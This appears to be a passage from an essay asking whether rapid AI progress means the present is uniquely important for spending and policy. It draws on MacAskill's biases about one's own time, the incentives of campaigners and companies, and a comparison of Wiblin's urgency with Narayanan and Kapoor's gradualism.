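A striking result from an AI company tends to raise confidence in both claims. In late 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest unsolved problems in mathematics, though nobody had yet verified the proof. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, then wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that what humanity does over the next year "will have great consequence". He was implicitly reacting to Alpöge's claim, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent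 Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

A correct proof would be evidence that AI can do more than we thought and that the transition may come sooner. But it would be very little help in judging whether a donor can do more good in 2027 than in 2035, and it might even count against the claim that the present is pivotal.

Suppose Maria thinks there is a 50% chance that the transition comes within ten years. If it does, she thinks there is a 40% chance that money spent now does much more good than money spent later. If it doesn't, she thinks there is no chance of that. So she gives the pivotal-present claim a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. News of the proof raises her first figure to 70%. If her second figure stays at 40%, the claim's probability rises to 28%. But if the news also convinces her that there is too little time left for most projects to work, her second figure might fall to 25%, and the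 claim's probability would fall to 17.5%.

### Biases about one's own time

MacAskill names two biases that could make people overrate their own period. The first is salience, meaning that we see the importance of events around us much more easily than that of distant ones. We can read about new AI models every week, but we know nothing about the technologies of 2300, and we take for granted much of what happened in the past.

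His example is Li Si, a philosopher who served the Chinese state of Qin and urged its ruler to conquer the rival lords immediately. Li Si said this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". He warned that if the ruler let it pass, the lords would recover their strength and form an alliance, and nobody would ever be able to conquer them.

Li Si was partly right. Qin had defeated its last rival by 221 BC, and emperors ruled China, with interruptions, until 1912. But Qin's own dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after its victory, and Li Si had no way to compare his moment with later ones. John Adams, later the second US president, similarly thought America's new institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years". MacAskill suggests that some American founders may have known how influential their time was. We can't tell which of these statements are true from how confident they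 sound.

The second is confirmation bias, the habit of collecting arguments for a conclusion instead of weighing both sides. MacAskill says he and Parfit might both be subject to it. They wanted the world to do far more to prevent extinction, so it would suit them if other people thought the risk was high, even if it was low. Similarly, someone who is sure that AI deserves more attention may too easily accept an argument for hurrying.

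In the 2019 post, MacAskill added that people have a poor record of judging new developments, having worried too much about trains, bicycles and the manure from horse-drawn carts, for example. He called these examples anecdotes and wanted someone to study how often people worry too much or too little. He also didn't want to dismiss an argument outright by pointing to a bias. Salience is a reason to check Li Si's claim that the lords would have formed an alliance, but checking it requires evidence about the lords.

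### Who gains from saying that time is short

Li Si was also an adviser who wanted his ruler to act. Modern campaigners are in much the same position, because few people will sign a petition about a distant problem. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to "act now" instead of waiting for another warning. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published a day later, welcomed calls by world leaders to rein in the race to superintelligence, but said that "the urgency of our shared situation requires practical solutions".

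Aguirre was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which both campaigns and makes grants. Funders can have their own reasons to think the chance to act will soon pass. For example, a grantmaker would find it awkward to tell its AI staff that the best plan is to spend nothing until 2040.

Companies gain from some kinds of urgency and lose from others. Investors will pay more for a company whose product seems likely to transform the economy soon. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, cites reports that Anthropic was preparing to raise more than $100 billion from the public. Its draft prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company has also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80% of it. Anthropic would owe that portion, which averages more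 than $40 billion a year, even if a government stopped it from training new models.

A company in that position has good reason both to say that powerful AI is close and to oppose a long pause. According to Common Dreams, Amodei calls the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" but still rejects a pause. He may well believe in both positions, but they also suit Anthropic.

Other people gain from saying there is plenty of time. A company that wants to avoid regulation can recommend more research, and a legislator can put off a difficult vote. Someone who manages an endowment, as David would, has more money to manage if spending is delayed.

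A claim is weaker evidence when the speaker has an incentive to make it, though it may still be true. Suppose a campaigner would say the window for action was closing 95% of the time when it was and 90% of the time when it wasn't. The announcement then has a Bayes factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so we learn almost nothing from it and have to examine the campaigner's reasons. Actions that involve a sacrifice are better evidence of what people believe. Anthropic made a sacrifice when it delayed its next model for at least six weeks, though its leaders could be sincere and still be wrong about the timing.

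### When the confusion does harm

Running the two claims together often does little harm. If the transition is near, people can influence it, and they will soon lose the chance, then both claims are true. In that case, a legislator who reasons that AI matters enormously and so we must act now has skipped several steps, but will probably vote the same way as a colleague who checked each one. Checking also takes time, which would be scarce.

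Confusing the two claims can lead to bad decisions when forecasts move later. Suppose Maria persuades her foundation's board to fund AI work, and her only argument is that transformative AI will arrive by 2028. If her forecast then moves to 2040, the board may cancel the whole programme. It would do better to spend less on emergency measures and more on training and research, but Maria gave it no reason to care about AI apart from the early date.

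A deadline can also pass without incident. Common Dreams reports that Hinton has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. He was giving a deadline for action, not predicting a disaster when the year ends. If the year passes with neither a law nor a catastrophe, he could still be right that Congress waited too long, but many people will decide that he was wrong about the danger as well as the deadline. As with Anthropic's eighteen months, they may disagree about what the deadline was for.

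People can also mistake doubt about timing for doubt about importance. Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars sounds like a dismissal of the whole subject, but Garfinkel thought it was more likely about timing. He wasn't sure whether Ng would consider the work worthwhile if he were living fifty years later. If Ng would, he disagrees with AI safety researchers about when to start, and could still support modest preparations today. Taken to mean that AI will never be dangerous, his comparison would imply that even those preparations are pointless.

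### Five questions for two statements

We can avoid much of this by turning the five conditions for a pivotal present into questions. After the elections of November 2026, Wiblin said in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the new Congress would sit during what may be "the two most important years for AI that ever occur". He hoped it would take major action in this "crucial window". Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades and want more research before governments restrict anyone. The table gives the answers each position seems to require.

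| Question | Wiblin | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Could the outcome go either way, and do we know which way is better? | Yes, and Congress can improve it | Yes, and good policy can limit the harm |
| Will the result last? | Probably, if no later years matter as much | The next few years won't settle it |
| Is the transition near? | It may come within about two years | No |
| Can people do useful work now? | Yes, Congress can pass several measures | Yes, mainly research and preparation |
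| Will the work be harder or less useful later? | Yes, if the window closes | No for restrictions, which research would improve |

Wiblin's account of Congress makes the fourth answer more precise. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Overriding a Trump veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat supported a strong AI bill, an override would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks getting them would be pretty hard, so he starts with smaller measures that are already popular in both parties.

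The fifth answer is harder to defend for all of these measures. Wiblin expects the range of measures that can win majorities in both parties to keep growing as concern rises, which by itself is a reason to wait for a better bill. Waiting is a mistake only where something will be lost in the meantime. That is clearly true of his proposal to make companies protect their models from theft by the Chinese government, since nobody can take back a model once it has been copied.

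Narayanan and Kapoor's case for doing research before imposing restrictions depends heavily on their answer to the third question. A reader who rejects their dates can still accept their answers to the first and fourth questions.

The two positions also overlap on some of the policies to pursue now. Wiblin thinks large majorities in Congress might support incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend both. They differ over export controls, which Wiblin expects Congress to strengthen. That dispute would remain even if transformative AI came later, because Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrated power doesn't depend on when it arrives.
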